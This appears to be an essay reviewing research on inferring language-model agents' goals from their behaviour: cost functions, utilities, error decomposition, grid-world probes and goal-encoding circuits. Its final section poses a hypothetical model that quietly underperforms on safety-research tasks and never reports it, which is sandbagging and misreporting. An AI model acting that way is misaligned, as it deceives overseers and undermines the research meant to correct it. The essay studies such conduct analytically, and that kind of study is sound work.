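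They applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four kinds of case: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. The models' decisions were fairly but not perfectly consistent with some set of costs. All the models had trouble describing the costs that their decisions implied and adopting different costs when the researchers specified them. The inferred costs predicted the models' decisions better than the stated costs did.

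Asking for the probability separately addresses one way an observer can mistake a belief for a goal. A model that diagnoses a condition too often may put too much weight on avoiding missed cases, or it may overestimate how common the condition is, and the two explanations call for different corrections. The method still assumes that the model uses its stated probability when it decides. Yamin and colleagues got similar results when they asked for the probability in other ways, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

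### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

If a model's ranking of outcomes describes its goals, the model should do more to bring about outcomes it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to models' choices between outcomes, in 28 combinations of model and subject area. The utilities predicted more than 85% of choices on held-out pairs in every combination, a good fit by the standards of this research.

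They then gave the models tasks framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether that outcome was in the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges compared the two entries in both orders so that the order wouldn't affect the result. According to the summary by Wang and colleagues, 8,400 such comparisons showed no reliable sign that the models did better work for outcomes they ranked higher.

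This resembles the outcome devaluation tests that psychologists run on animals. By that standard, the models' work was not directed at the outcomes. But a model may already be doing its best in both versions, or trying harder may not improve its entry. It may also regard the sponsor as fictional, and so have no reason to treat the two versions differently. The result is still a problem for anyone who reads a utility function fitted to such answers as a list of the model's goals, because the function fit the answers well but the goals made no visible difference to the model's work.

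### Errors in long tasks

An agent that pursues a wrong goal over many steps should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is consistent, using a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average attempt falls from the target, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. If a model misses by +2 every time, its bias² is 4 and its variance is 0. If it misses by +2 half the time and by −2 the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. The total error is 4 in both cases, but only the first model seems to be aiming at a different target. The researchers call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

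The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more inconsistent than shorter ones, though about equally successful.

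The effect of a model's size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent can't do this after an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They limit this conclusion to tasks whose training objective was about right, and expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. The models they tested all date from 2025, so the results may not hold for more recent ones.

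Neither half of the decomposition reliably indicates an agent's goals. A consistent error may come from a consistent misunderstanding, as with Denver's population, rather than a different aim. An agent that wanted a project to fail could also break something different each time, and most of its error would then count as variance. The measure shows whether attempts produce similar results, which is useful evidence about a goal only when pursuing that goal would produce those results.

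They argue on theoretical grounds that very few of all possible systems of this kind steer towards a fixed goal, so we should not expect models to do so without considerable effort. This argument seems right but incomplete, because developers don't pick systems at random, and training on long tasks rewards the ability to keep steering towards a result.

### A goal that the observer already knows

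Researchers can check these inferences in grid worlds, where they set the goal and can calculate every best move. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way to a marked square. It chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as moving right.

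The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67% of the time. An observer who saw only these moves might conclude that the model wanted keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys usually lead to progress. A person who picks up every key in a game may also be following a sound general rule without having any interest in keys.

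They also trained a small program, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the goal, the walls and its own position from the network's activity. The reconstructed maps were blurred. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been pursuing the goal with a poor map when it appeared not to be pursuing it. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since at least one of the four possible moves is correct on almost any map. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

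Okcu and colleagues used the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door, and recorded 3,194 decisions. They used the moves and the network's activity to infer how much the model valued each state, assuming that it compared only the states one move away. The inferred values predicted 29% of moves in new states when the model had to answer at once, and 45% when it reasoned first. Guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time.

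The method might have predicted poorly because it was too crude, so the researchers also fitted it to the best moves instead of the model's own. In a separate experiment with four rooms, this raised the method's accuracy from 45% to 96%. The information needed to rank the moves correctly was therefore present in the network, but the model's choices did not follow it closely. In three cases, the model walked into a wall it had correctly reported.

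This is a problem for inferring goals from choices even when the goal is simple and the observer knows it in advance. The model was explicitly told to reach the goal and had information about how to get there, yet a reward function inferred from its moves predicted fewer than half of them. Okcu and colleagues place the failure in the step from information to action, which distinguishes it from a wrong goal or a false belief. They caution, however, that their inferred values are not the model's true ones and that a probe shows only what information is available.

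The model's preferences among moves were also easy to change. The researchers added one sentence to its reasoning asserting that its second choice was correct. The model always switched its preference to that move when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 95%.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) may explain why text has so much influence. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a model for writing code, lists of two to four sub-tasks to program in order. They found 122 components of the network whose output carries the next sub-task. From this output, they could usually identify the sub-task before the model began to write code for it. When they copied the output into the model while it was writing a program in another language, it usually wrote different code for the same operation.

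This internal sign of the sub-task persisted while the model wrote, but the model apparently didn't store it. A network of this type can pass information forward through only a limited number of layers, so Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model rereads the instructions as it goes, compares them with what it has written so far, and works out what remains. Partway through a sub-task, they altered what the components took from the instructions, and the model switched to a different sub-task.

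This is better evidence of a goal than a series of consistent choices, because it identifies something that comes before the action and helps produce it. But the goals were short and came from the user. If the account is right, the model stays on course through a long task largely because of the text in its context. A goal that appears nowhere in that text would have to influence each step in some other way, for example through dispositions that training built into the network.

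### A pattern across many tasks

An observer might try to infer such a disposition from a pattern in a model's work. Suppose a laboratory gives a model matched programming tasks. The model completes 10% of the graded items when told the work is safety research, and 16% when told it is research on making models more capable. It never mentions that its work on the safety tasks is worse.

The comparison is informative because the work is matched and only its stated purpose changes, so a lack of skill would lower both figures. The difference is visible only over many tasks. If the model would fail 84 of every 100 items anyway, only about 6 of its 90 failures on safety research are due to the framing, and nobody could tell from a single failure whether it was one of those 6.

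The pattern therefore supports the prediction that the model will do worse when it thinks its work is safety research. It also supports part of an explanation, which is that the purpose of the work affects the model's effort. Someone making the chaining inference would go further and conclude that the model wants safety research to fail, because each piece of poor work slows the research a little and the pieces add up to a substantial delay.

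But some safety research involves work that a model might have ethical doubts about, such as teaching other models to deceive so that researchers can study the result. The model may be avoiding work it has doubts about, one task at a time, without any aim concerning safety research as a whole. The two explanations make different predictions about tasks that separate the doubts from the subject:

| Task | If the model avoids work it has doubts about | If the model wants safety research to fail |
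|---|---|---|
| Safety research that raises no doubts | Normal work | Poor work |
| Capabilities research that raises the same doubts | Poor work | Normal work |

If the model did its worst work on tasks it had expressed doubts about, that would favour the first explanation, but an experiment that varied only the doubts would give stronger evidence. Training might also have rewarded the model for appearing to comply when it would otherwise have refused, which would produce hidden poor work without any larger plan. The concealment would still be serious, but the delay to safety research would be a combined effect of the model's choices rather than its goal.
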